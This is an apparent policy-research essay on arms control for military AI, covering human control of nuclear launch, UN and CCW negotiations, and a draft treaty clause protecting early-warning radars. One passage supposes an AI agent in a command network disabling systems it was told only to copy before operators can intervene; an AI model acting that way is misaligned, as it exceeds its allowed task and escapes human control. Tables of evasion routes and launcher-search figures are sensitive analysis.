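A rule against something neither side wants to do can still be useful. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) describes law as a way for states to establish what they expect of each other. If both governments know that reactors are off limits, each has a little less reason to fear an attack, and so to strike first. Pakistan's fears of an attack in May 1998 suggest that this reassurance is limited.

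### Humanitarian and strategic rules

Humanitarian rules are open to every state, and exceptions are harder to leave out because negotiators want governments that expect to fight to join, and those governments want to keep some freedom of action. Strategic rules usually have two parties, each of which can see what it gets in return. They tend to have fewer exceptions for military need, but they may be easier to leave. Either party could leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice, whereas a state that is at war when its notice to leave Protocol I expires stays bound until the war ends.

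Humanitarian rules and strategic bargains also treat an opponent's violations differently. A strategic bargain has little purpose if only one side keeps it. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) explains that the Geneva Conventions require humane conduct whatever the enemy does, but that states and soldiers still expect restraint in return.

One rule may serve several motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as separate aims, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. Britain likewise supported the submarine rule out of concern for both sailors and its own trade.

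Most of the strategic rules have had an easier test than the humanitarian rules, which helps explain why they look more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and their agreement on command networks did not apply in war. The humanitarian rules got their poor reputation in wars between states that had agreed to them, including the war in Ukraine.

The India–Pakistan ban is the best case for comparison because it is strategic and also applies during fighting. But it has never been tested in a major war, so the table does not show that a strategic rule would hold up better in one than a humanitarian rule.

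### The sceptics and the decline of inspection

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that the United States obeys agreements even when its adversaries ignore them. In the foreword, the nuclear strategist Keith Payne revives Colin Gray's argument that arms control "must fail" between hostile states because their political relations must improve first. Dodge does not reject all negotiations, but she wants a designated team to check American positions for wishful thinking.

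Krasnoyarsk supports part of this argument. The Soviet Union cheated for years and gave up the radar only when Gorbachev wanted better relations. But the United States broke its promise too, abandoning the submarine rule within hours of entering the war. Dodge also cites the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972 as proof that American restraint on missile defence went unrewarded, but the ABM Treaty did not limit warheads, and the United States was adding them too. She is also wrong that the treaty banned American research on missile defence; it restricted testing and deployment.

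*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a review from Uppsala University, offers some support for Gray. Of the 128 treaties it covers from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START, which has now expired. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust when both sides are highly vulnerable.

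Coe and Vaynman would argue that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. In a later book, Vaynman also argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement, and that rivals who had expected deception may then accept intensive inspection. This explanation fits Gorbachev's Soviet Union well.

Agreements without inspectors seem to need less goodwill. The superpowers signed the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam War, and India and Pakistan signed their ban on attacking each other's nuclear facilities less than two years after the Brasstacks crisis. Gray's argument is therefore stronger for agreements that require intrusive inspection than for those that don't.

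The decline of inspection matters less for rules about targets than for limits on weapons. A government may need inspectors to find a hidden missile factory, but it will notice an attack on its own reactor. Inspectors don't necessarily prevent attacks either, since drones have hit the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant even though IAEA experts live there.

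## Limits on military AI that states have accepted or are negotiating

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans, not AI, in charge of decisions to launch their nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state is known to have promised comparable limits on using AI to find, track or attack another state's nuclear-related infrastructure.

India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 illustrate the difference. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani think tank, report that India's BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear planning offices. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. As far as anyone knows, people chose the target, and India's own nuclear weapons stayed under human control. India could therefore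 have made every existing promise about human control and still carried out the strike.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) cites this as a case of AI-enabled weapons attacking nuclear-related infrastructure. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because India may have wanted to hit only the air base, and outsiders cannot tell how much the missile's software did.

### Human control over nuclear launch

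On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, with no definitions and no means of checking compliance.

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. They undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. If warning software reported missiles that did not exist, and a president believed it and ordered a launch, the order would be consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision. The three-country promise covers "informing" decisions, so it also requires human involvement in producing the warning.

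Leaders give up little by making either promise, since few of them want software to start a nuclear war without their approval. The same was true of the promise in the 1971 accidents agreement to prevent unauthorised use. Soviet planners did, however, consider a fully automatic retaliation system in the 1980s before settling on one with a human crew.

A more practical problem is that human control can mean very little. Su and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. An officer with two minutes and one recommended option is formally in control but has little chance to question the recommendation. Kimball points out that states have no agreed definitions of human control and no way to hold each other to it. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according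 to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to analyzing large data streams, which the promises allow.

### The sentence left out of the 2023 declaration

In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a list of voluntary good practices for other countries to endorse. The first version included the 2022 promise on nuclear decisions, but the final version, published that November, did not. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes the declaration as recommending human involvement in all nuclear decisions, but only the February text did so.

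The omission did not signal a change in American policy. The Biden administration had made the same promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy and repeated it in an AI policy document in October 2024. The most likely explanation, inferred from the circumstances, is that Washington wanted many countries to endorse the declaration, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. A sentence about nuclear decisions gave those countries nothing to carry out, and some may have disliked endorsing any text that treated nuclear use as acceptable. Even with the sentence restored, the declaration would not restrict attacks on another state's nuclear forces.

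### The General Assembly votes

In 2025, Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also lists "exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI, but it does not call on states to refrain from intruding into each other's systems.

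The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that no nuclear-armed state voted for this one.

| State | Public position on human control of nuclear use | Vote in 2025 |
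| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2022 working paper; 2024 statement with China; 2024 summit blueprint | Against |
| Britain and France | 2022 working paper; 2024 summit blueprint | Against |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained |
| Pakistan | 2024 summit blueprint | Abstained |
| India | No formal promise known; retired officers have urged human oversight | Abstained |
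| Russia | No formal promise known; Russian experts broadly favour human control | Against |
| Israel and North Korea | None known | Against |

The blueprint in the table came from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. It is voluntary too.

Britain and France voted against a resolution even though it quotes their policy with approval. One probable reason is that they had promised human control over certain actions, whereas the resolution calls for it over entire command, control and communications systems. The resolution also calls on governments to tell others how they carry out their policies, and it describes disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war, a claim that states relying on nuclear deterrence tend to resist.

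A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as the opponents. The American delegation objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

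The resolution set up informal discussions, held in Geneva in June 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that participants considered a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems and several weaker options. Such a ban would protect missile launchers and reactors from AI-enabled targeting, but only by protecting every other target too. Russia opposed any binding measure.

The 2025 nuclear resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In November 2026, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction, according to *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons,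 at a conference that all nine of those states boycotted, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Both initiatives concern how a state controls its own weapons.

### What the talks on autonomous weapons would limit

Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the parent treaty of the incendiary protocol, come closer to the question of targets. The UN describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, as quoted by the legal news service Jurist. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

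This definition leaves out much of what AI could contribute to an attack on nuclear forces. Software that searches satellite images for missile launchers and passes the coordinates to an officer is not an autonomous weapon if the officer orders the strike. Most of the drones in Operation Spider's Web probably fall outside the definition too, because pilots were flying them. Those that lost their signal and continued might fall within it, depending on whether their software selected the aircraft to attack. The Arms Control Association has proposed requiring autonomous weapons to shut down when they lose contact with their operators, a rule that would have stopped those drones.

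The CCW's expert group agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack, as well as how long, over what area and on what scale it operates. Later working drafts kept these ideas but set no numbers, so a commander would have to choose the limits for each operation.

Limits on time and area could make mobile missiles much harder to hunt. A launcher travelling at 60 km/h could reach any point in a circle of 100 square km in less than six minutes. A drone confined to an area of that size would have to arrive within that time to cover every possible position. A drone allowed to search thousands of square km for a whole day could instead wait for the launcher to leave its shelter. Even strict limits would not protect a silo or a fixed radar, because the attacker already knows where it is.

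A limit on types of target could in principle exclude nuclear forces, but the software would have to recognise them. Some aircraft, such as Russia's bombers, can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the only safe instruction would be not to attack any of them.

### The Red Cross proposal and the missile launcher

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter rules since 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. They would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by confining them to objects that are "military objectives by nature".

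Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a school becomes a military objective through use if soldiers are firing from it, and stops being one after they leave. Software may be able to recognise a tank from its shape, but judging what is happening inside a school is much harder, and the ICRC's proposal would leave that judgement to people.

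The ICRC did not design this test for nuclear installations, but it gives fairly clear answers for most of them.

| Target | Military by nature? | Could an autonomous weapon attack it under this test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile launcher or bomber | Yes | Yes |
| Military missile-warning radar | Yes | Yes |
| Warhead store | Yes, as a weapons depot | Yes, but the danger to civilians might still rule it out |
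| Communications satellite with civilian and military users | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Civilian power reactor | No, even if it supplies an army base | No |
| Enrichment plant | Disputed, if the owner may be making bomb material | Depends on who decides |

A missile launcher and a military radar would therefore easily qualify as permitted targets. The ICRC also suggests using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. A nuclear missile launcher in an empty forest would then be close to an ideal target, although destroying it might convince its owner that a disarming attack had begun. The proposal would usefully protect reactors, but it would direct autonomous weapons towards the forces a state needs for a second strike.

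The ICRC's proposal is meant to protect civilians, so governments that also wanted to protect nuclear deterrence would have to add an exception for some objects that are military by nature.

### The November 2026 review conference

When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

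Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The majority argued that states had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Jurist reports that Russia replied that those laws already cover autonomous weapons, and that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either country could block the proposal.

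Løvold describes how the text was weakened in closed meetings during the last two days. The "protocol" became an "instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 they had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

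According to Jurist's summary, the conference's draft final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, so a treaty may not follow.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The result is a small step forward, because the group must now write an instrument, whereas its previous task was to formulate "elements" of one. But the countries that opposed binding rules in 2026 will be able to block them again in 2028.

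Support outside the CCW remains broad. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign has also reported 163 states in favour of such a resolution, probably in the 2026 vote. Supporters could use the Assembly to negotiate a treaty without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless that country joined.

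### Nuclear installations in these texts

None of the adopted texts described here names nuclear-related infrastructure as off limits to AI-enabled targeting, and no draft in the autonomous weapons talks is known to do so. Older rules still apply when an attacker uses AI. Article 56 restricts attacks on nuclear power stations whether a pilot or software selects the target, and the India–Pakistan agreement covers "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation. No such rule covers most launchers, warning radars and command posts.

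The Arms Control Association attributes part of this gap to the focus of the autonomous weapons talks, which deal mainly with battlefield violations of the laws of war and less with nuclear risks. The CCW is also an awkward place to close it, because nuclear-armed states would have to discuss which of their forces most need protection in front of governments that want those forces abolished. The United States and China avoided that problem in Lima by making their statement bilaterally.

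## How a limit on AI-enabled targeting of nuclear infrastructure could be written

Researchers and campaigners have proposed the kind of limits missing from the official talks, though mostly in a sentence or two. In October 2025, Su and colleagues suggested steps to ensure that states do not use aerial drones, undersea drones or loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target) against nuclear infrastructure. States could refrain on their own, agree with others to refrain, or restrict exports. Su and colleagues did not provide a list of sites or a draft text.

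Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican in July 2026 adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It calls for a treaty against reckless use of AI inside a state's own nuclear command systems. Its only statement on targeting is that "we must prevent the malicious use" of AI in cyber operations and attacks against critical nuclear infrastructure. This wording would restrain very little, because a government that bombs a missile base in wartime will not consider its purpose malicious.

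*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026) comes closest to a usable text, with 15 draft rules for a voluntary code on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The model is the 2002 Hague code on ballistic missiles, under which 144 states have agreed to announce launches in advance and declare their missile policies every year. Under two of Crawford's rules, states at war with a nuclear-armed state should not attack its high command, its national technical means or the rest of its NC3.

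### Five things a rule could forbid

| What the rule forbids | Precedent | What outsiders could observe | How a state could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking listed sites by any means | India–Pakistan agreement, 1988 | Damage, on satellite images | Help a partner do it; cut the site's power instead; call it an accident |
| Letting autonomous weapons engage nuclear sites | Incendiary protocol, 1980 | The type of weapon, from wreckage or video, but not who or what chose the target | Add an operator who approves everything |
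| Sending AI agents into command networks | Agreement on dangerous military activities, 1989 | Almost nothing, unless the victim finds the intruder | Attack through other countries' computers; put a person nominally in charge |
| Continuously tracking launchers or submarines | Incidents-at-sea agreement, 1972; proposed submarine safe zones | Ships, aircraft and some undersea drones, but not what analysts do with images | Claim to be following something else; piece together separate sightings |
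| Testing or deploying sensors suited to tracking | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites, large undersea drones, exercises | Buy commercial images; rely on allies; describe the sensors as conventional |

A ban on attacking listed sites does not need to mention AI. The victim of a strike would have to show only that the other side hit the site, which is much easier than showing that software picked it. Crawford supports this approach for command systems. So did some of the 20 specialists at a July 2026 meeting, according to *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Armed forces would give up a lot under such a ban, because they could not attack the site even with a piloted bomber.

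The ban on autonomous weapons is closest to what Su and colleagues suggest. Armed forces could accept it fairly easily because they could still hit the same radar with a missile aimed by an officer, but for the same reason it would protect the radar poorly. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists a variant that outsiders could check more easily, a limit on deploying autonomous systems in contested areas. A satellite can photograph a ship carrying drones in a disputed strait, regardless of what the drones' software does.

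Most proposals to keep intruders out of command networks do not single out AI. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, suggests a political commitment against cyber operations of any kind on nuclear forces or NC3, and the Nobel declaration also calls on nuclear-armed states to prevent such operations. A general rule is sensible because a victim who finds malware may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent put it there. A separate rule for agents would still be useful, because an agent that changes its plan as it explores a network might disable something its operators had told it only to copy, and do so before they could stop it. For its own safety, a government could forbid its operators from using such agents in these networks, even without a treaty.

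For encounters at sea, Su and colleagues propose building on a 2014 code of conduct for warships that meet unexpectedly, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. They want talks on safe underwater conduct for autonomous vessels and other AI-enabled systems. The Pugwash report also lists AI that helps a counterforce strategy among the uses that most need rules. Neither source defines continuous tracking. A definition could set a minimum time between sightings, but only the tracking state would know how often its analysts had found a particular launcher.

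Pimpale raises the remaining option, a treaty that caps satellite constellations, though he doubts that the country ahead in AI would sign it.

### What outsiders can see

Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No such instrument exists for AI, and methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network are not yet good enough to settle a dispute.

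Even a perfect inspection of software would soon be out of date. An army could show inspectors a program that recognises tanks, then load one that recognises missile launchers the next morning without moving any vehicles. Su and colleagues mention a Chinese radar satellite, Taijing-4 03, that took images of the American naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, and is believed to carry AI processors that can analyse images in orbit to identify targets. Other countries can track the satellite's path, but they cannot see which targets its software is set to identify.

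But they can count satellites, and the number matters a great deal for tracking mobile missiles. Suppose that radar satellites pass over a region every 30 minutes, as Pimpale estimates they do now, and that adding satellites shortens the gap in proportion. The table shows how a shorter gap affects the search for a launcher driving at 60 km/h, using Li's figure of 16.5 square km destroyed per warhead.

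| Radar satellites compared with now | Gap between passes | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number | 30 minutes | 2,800 square km | 170 |
| Twice as many | 15 minutes | 710 square km | 43 |
| Three times as many | 10 minutes | 310 square km | 19 |
| Six times as many | 5 minutes | 79 square km | 5 |

The figures leave out the warhead's flight time, during which the launcher can keep driving, and assume that the launcher was in the open when the satellite passed. Still, they show why a cap could work without inspecting software. AI can shorten the time it takes to read an image, but not the wait for the next satellite pass. The cap would have to include commercial and allied satellites, or a government could buy images from them to make up for the missing passes.

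A cap may not be achievable, but advance notice would provide some of the benefit. Péczeli describes a proposal by Linton Brooks for the United States and Russia to exchange plans for their missile interceptors covering, for example, the next ten years, update them annually, and give perhaps three years' notice of changes. The same arrangement for radar satellites would make the secret build-up in Pimpale's scenario much harder, and three years would give a defender ample time to put up netting and decoys.

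Countries can also see how far apart satellites are in orbit. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed that countries keep their satellites at least 700 km from each other's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of missile launches. A satellite approaching at 100 metres a second would take almost two hours to cover that distance, and the owner of the satellite being approached could see it coming.

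Exercises are more ambiguous. If a country practises using satellite images to direct bombers to a moving lorry, its rivals may notice, but the lorry could represent either a nuclear missile or ordinary rocket artillery.

### A draft clause for early-warning radars

Early-warning radars are the easiest place to start. They are large and few in number, they do not move, and both the United States and Russia depend on them. An illustrative clause for a treaty between those two countries might read:

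1. Neither party will attack a listed radar or put it out of action, by any means, in peace or war, or help another state to do so.
2. Each party may list up to 12 large, fixed radars that warn of long-range missile attack, on its own territory or an ally's. It gives their exact coordinates every 1 January and whenever the list changes.
3. A listed radar keeps its protection when its data also help conventional forces.
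4. The owner keeps other military objectives, except short-range defences, at least 5 km from the radar. The other party may attack any that are closer if it can avoid damaging the radar.
5. Each party enters the list in all software that proposes targets and all weapons that select them. Only its head of state or government may remove an entry.
6. If a listed radar stops working for an unknown reason, its owner may ask the other party about it, and that party answers within an hour.

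AI appears only in the fifth paragraph, and only by implication. Attacking a listed radar violates the first paragraph whether a general or a program selected it as the target, and the words "by any means" cover jamming and malware.

The definition combines size, function and a list. Defining the radars by function alone would cause disputes, because many air-defence radars can detect some ballistic missiles. Size is easier to judge from space, at least for the antenna, and the ABM Treaty's limit of three million (power in watts times antenna area in square metres) could serve as the threshold. Small mobile air-defence radars fall far below it. The list determines which large radars are protected, and the cap stops a government from listing every antenna it owns. The definition has to include radars on allied territory because some American warning radars are abroad, including the one at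 Thule in Greenland.

Drafters might want to exclude any radar that guides interceptors, since guiding them makes the radar part of a weapon. But this would leave the United States with few radars to list, because its warning radars supply tracking data to the interceptors in Alaska and California.

The rule on dual-use sites is the hardest for an attacker to accept. Russia's radar near Armavir, which Ukrainian drones hit in 2024, may have detected American-made missiles on their way to Crimea. If a radar lost its protection whenever it helped conventional defences, Armavir would have lost it. Russia could have promised to stop passing on the data, but nobody outside Russia could have checked. If the radar stays protected, the attacker may lose more missiles, but it can still destroy the air-defence batteries that shoot them down and the batteries' own radars.

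Crawford would reduce the overlap differently, by giving nuclear forces communications networks that conventional forces do not share. The Pentagon plans instead to integrate the two, according to the Arms Control Association. Separate networks would make it easier to keep a promise to spare the nuclear ones, but an enemy that decided to break the promise would also know exactly which networks to cut.

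The clause must apply in wartime. The 1989 agreement on command networks applies only in peacetime, which made it easier to sign. The same limit here would add little, because bombing a radar in peacetime is already an act of war. The new duty matters once fighting has begun and the radar has become a lawful target. The treaty's withdrawal article should follow Protocol I, so that a party that gives notice during a war stays bound until the war ends.

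The clause has no exception for military necessity. An attacker would be most tempted to claim one when it wanted to hide a missile strike from the other side's radars, which is when the other side most needs them. Drafters probably should not let the clause lapse after a nuclear explosion on a party's territory, because a leader who has suffered one nuclear strike still has to judge whether another is coming.

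Notification goes further than the 1971 accidents agreement, which requires each side to report signs of interference but not to answer questions about them. The one-hour deadline is far too long if missiles are on their way, since one fired from a submarine could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. It is meant for a fire, a computer failure or a drone from a third country, when a quick denial, backed by whatever the other side knows, could calm a government that fears a larger attack is starting.

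### Why a list does not suit launchers and submarines

An enemy would learn almost nothing new from a list of radars, but a list of mobile launchers would reveal their locations, which must stay secret for the launchers to survive.

Listing only approximate coordinates would still leave mobile missile launchers open to attack. The lists that India and Pakistan exchange may locate a site only to within a circle of about 113 square km. An attacker could cover that area with seven 100-kiloton warheads, a small number for a large nuclear power. The owner would also have to send new coordinates whenever the launcher moved, since a vehicle at 60 km/h can cross the circle in 12 minutes. A list would make American missile submarines more vulnerable, because the navy would have to start collecting positions that only the crews now know.

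States could list the garrisons where launchers spend most of their time in peacetime. That would give the launchers some protection against a surprise attack, but they would lose it when they dispersed in a crisis.

A rule could instead protect a type of vehicle wherever it is. An attacker would then have to recognise the vehicle to spare it, and software that can recognise it can also be used to hunt it. To prevent mistakes, the owner would have to supply pictures of its launchers from many angles and in different weather, and these would be well suited to training an enemy's targeting software. The owner might also disguise rocket artillery as protected launchers. Forces that survive by hiding are therefore better served by limits on what the other side does, such as following submarines in peacetime or enlarging its satellite fleet without notice.

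### Putting a no-strike rule into software

Military planners already check proposed targets against no-strike lists. Software can do the same for every target it proposes, with a simple test that blocks the strike if

*d* < *r* + *e* + *u*,

where *d* is the distance from the aim point to the edge of the protected site, *r* is the distance at which the weapon does damage, *e* is the likely aiming error and *u* is the uncertainty in the site's recorded position.

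Suppose a weapon does damage out to 50 metres and usually lands within 10 metres of its aim point. If the register gives a radar's position to within 10 metres, the software adds these distances and blocks any aim point within 70 metres of the listed position. If the listed position could be wrong by 6 km, as on the Indian and Pakistani lists, the software has to block everything within about 6 km. Commanders would not accept such a large blocked area around an air base for long. The draft clause therefore requires exact coordinates, and listing them reveals nothing new when the radar is visible on public satellite images.

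The check should run at least twice, once when the software proposes a target and again inside the weapon. A drone that loses contact with its pilot cannot check a building against a list held at headquarters, so it has to store the protected areas in memory. It also has to determine its position, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The safest rule would be not to attack when the drone cannot determine its position reliably, though an enemy could then defeat it by jamming.

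The limit would work only with good data on the protected sites. Each entry in the list needs the outline of the site, because a single point may miss a building at the far end. It also needs the date somebody last confirmed it, and links to anything the site depends on, such as a reactor's outside power lines. Somebody also has to look for new sites and for old ones whose use has changed.

A strike on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran shows what can go wrong when such data are poor. On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123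 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports these findings, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

How much AI was to blame for the Iran school strike is still disputed. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which, according to Newsweek, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, and added that the results of an investigation begun in March had not yet been released.

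A no-strike check would have saved the school only if the register listed it as a school. If the entry was missing, or still listed the building as part of a military site, software could have applied the rule correctly and still approved the strike. Speed makes such errors more dangerous, because at 1,000 targets a day planners have an average of 86 seconds per target. A large staff can work on many targets at once, but the staff cuts Bloomberg reported would have made that harder.

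US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help if the software compares the register with new images and sends any changes to an analyst, but it will not help if the software only repeats the first program's result from the same old image.

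Keeping accurate data on early-warning radars is much easier than on schools. The radars are few and rarely change, and under the draft clause their owner would supply and correct the coordinates. A new enrichment plant or a temporary command post would be harder, because its owner may prefer to keep it secret.

Outsiders would still not know whether the list was in the software. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The Pugwash report mentions technical interlocks and limits on silent software updates. A country could make the no-strike check an interlock that needs two officials' keys to change, and record every change in a log that cannot be edited. These measures would guard against a hurried commander or a careless contractor, but not against a government that had decided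 to cheat, because that government would hold the keys.

A demonstration might reassure the other side a little. Péczeli has proposed inviting Russian observers to measure an American interceptor's speed with their own instruments. Observers could likewise give a targeting system the coordinates of a listed radar and see whether it rejects them. But the system's code would be easier to change after the test than an interceptor's top speed.

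### Why a leading state might sign

Pimpale objects to any treaty on the grounds that the country ahead in AI has no reason to join one that would benefit only the country behind. He thinks arms control has worked only where both sides bore similar burdens.

Part of the answer is in his own list of what a lagging country might do: build more missiles, raise its level of alert, corrupt its rival's AI training data, sabotage the training itself or, at the extreme, attack data centres. Much of the harm would fall on the leader, including a greater risk that a false alarm starts a nuclear war. The leader would also be giving up less than it seems, since no country can yet find all of another's missile submarines and the lead might not last.

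This reply is much stronger for radars than for tracking. The United States and Russia would each lose a great deal if the other blinded its warning systems, regardless of which has the better AI, and Washington was already worried by the strikes on Russia's radars in 2024. Péczeli observes that arms control often confirms choices governments have already made, and a promise to spare radars may come close to doing that. A government that believed it would soon be able to disarm its rival would be far less willing to limit its own satellites, and fear of the rival's reaction might not change its mind.

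The United States might accept a limit on radar satellites in return for a limit on new warheads. Péczeli, writing in 2024, judged that Russia and China could expand their nuclear forces faster than the United States, which had the advantage in advanced chips. The trade would give each side something it wanted, but it would require a much larger negotiation than a limit on radar satellites alone.

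### Conventional war and the same sensors

The sensors that navies need to find attack submarines, and that armies need to find conventional missile launchers, could also find nuclear-armed submarines and launchers. Péczeli concludes that states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on some dual-use technologies.

This objection is probably decisive against a ban on sensors. An American commander preparing for a war over Taiwan would want to find China's conventional missiles before they hit his airfields and ships, and would not give up radar satellites to reassure Beijing about its nuclear missiles. A requirement to give advance notice of new satellites would let him keep all the sensors he has.

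The objection is weaker against a ban on attacking particular sites, because an air force can keep all its satellites and drones and still not attack 12 radars. It would lose the chance to disable those radars before a conventional missile attack, which is a real but limited sacrifice.

### Assets placed beside protected sites

If an enemy may not bomb a radar, the radar's owner has a reason to park aircraft, fuel or command vehicles next to it. The obvious answer is to require a safe distance between them. Crawford's code already includes a rule against keeping nuclear weapons beside a state's high command or warning sites. Her reason is that an enemy attacking the weapons would destroy the warning system too.

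The Hague Convention's undefined "adequate distance" caused years of trouble, so the draft clause specifies five kilometres. That distance leaves room to attack a misplaced missile battery with a guided weapon without damaging the radar, and satellite images can show whether the owner is complying. The owner also benefits from complying, because anything it puts beside the radar may draw fire towards an installation it badly needs. Owners might have to move some existing bases near radars or accept that those bases remain targets.

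The same solution would fail for command posts close to an air base, such as Pakistan's nuclear planning offices near Nur Khan, so it would be better to leave these posts out of a first agreement.
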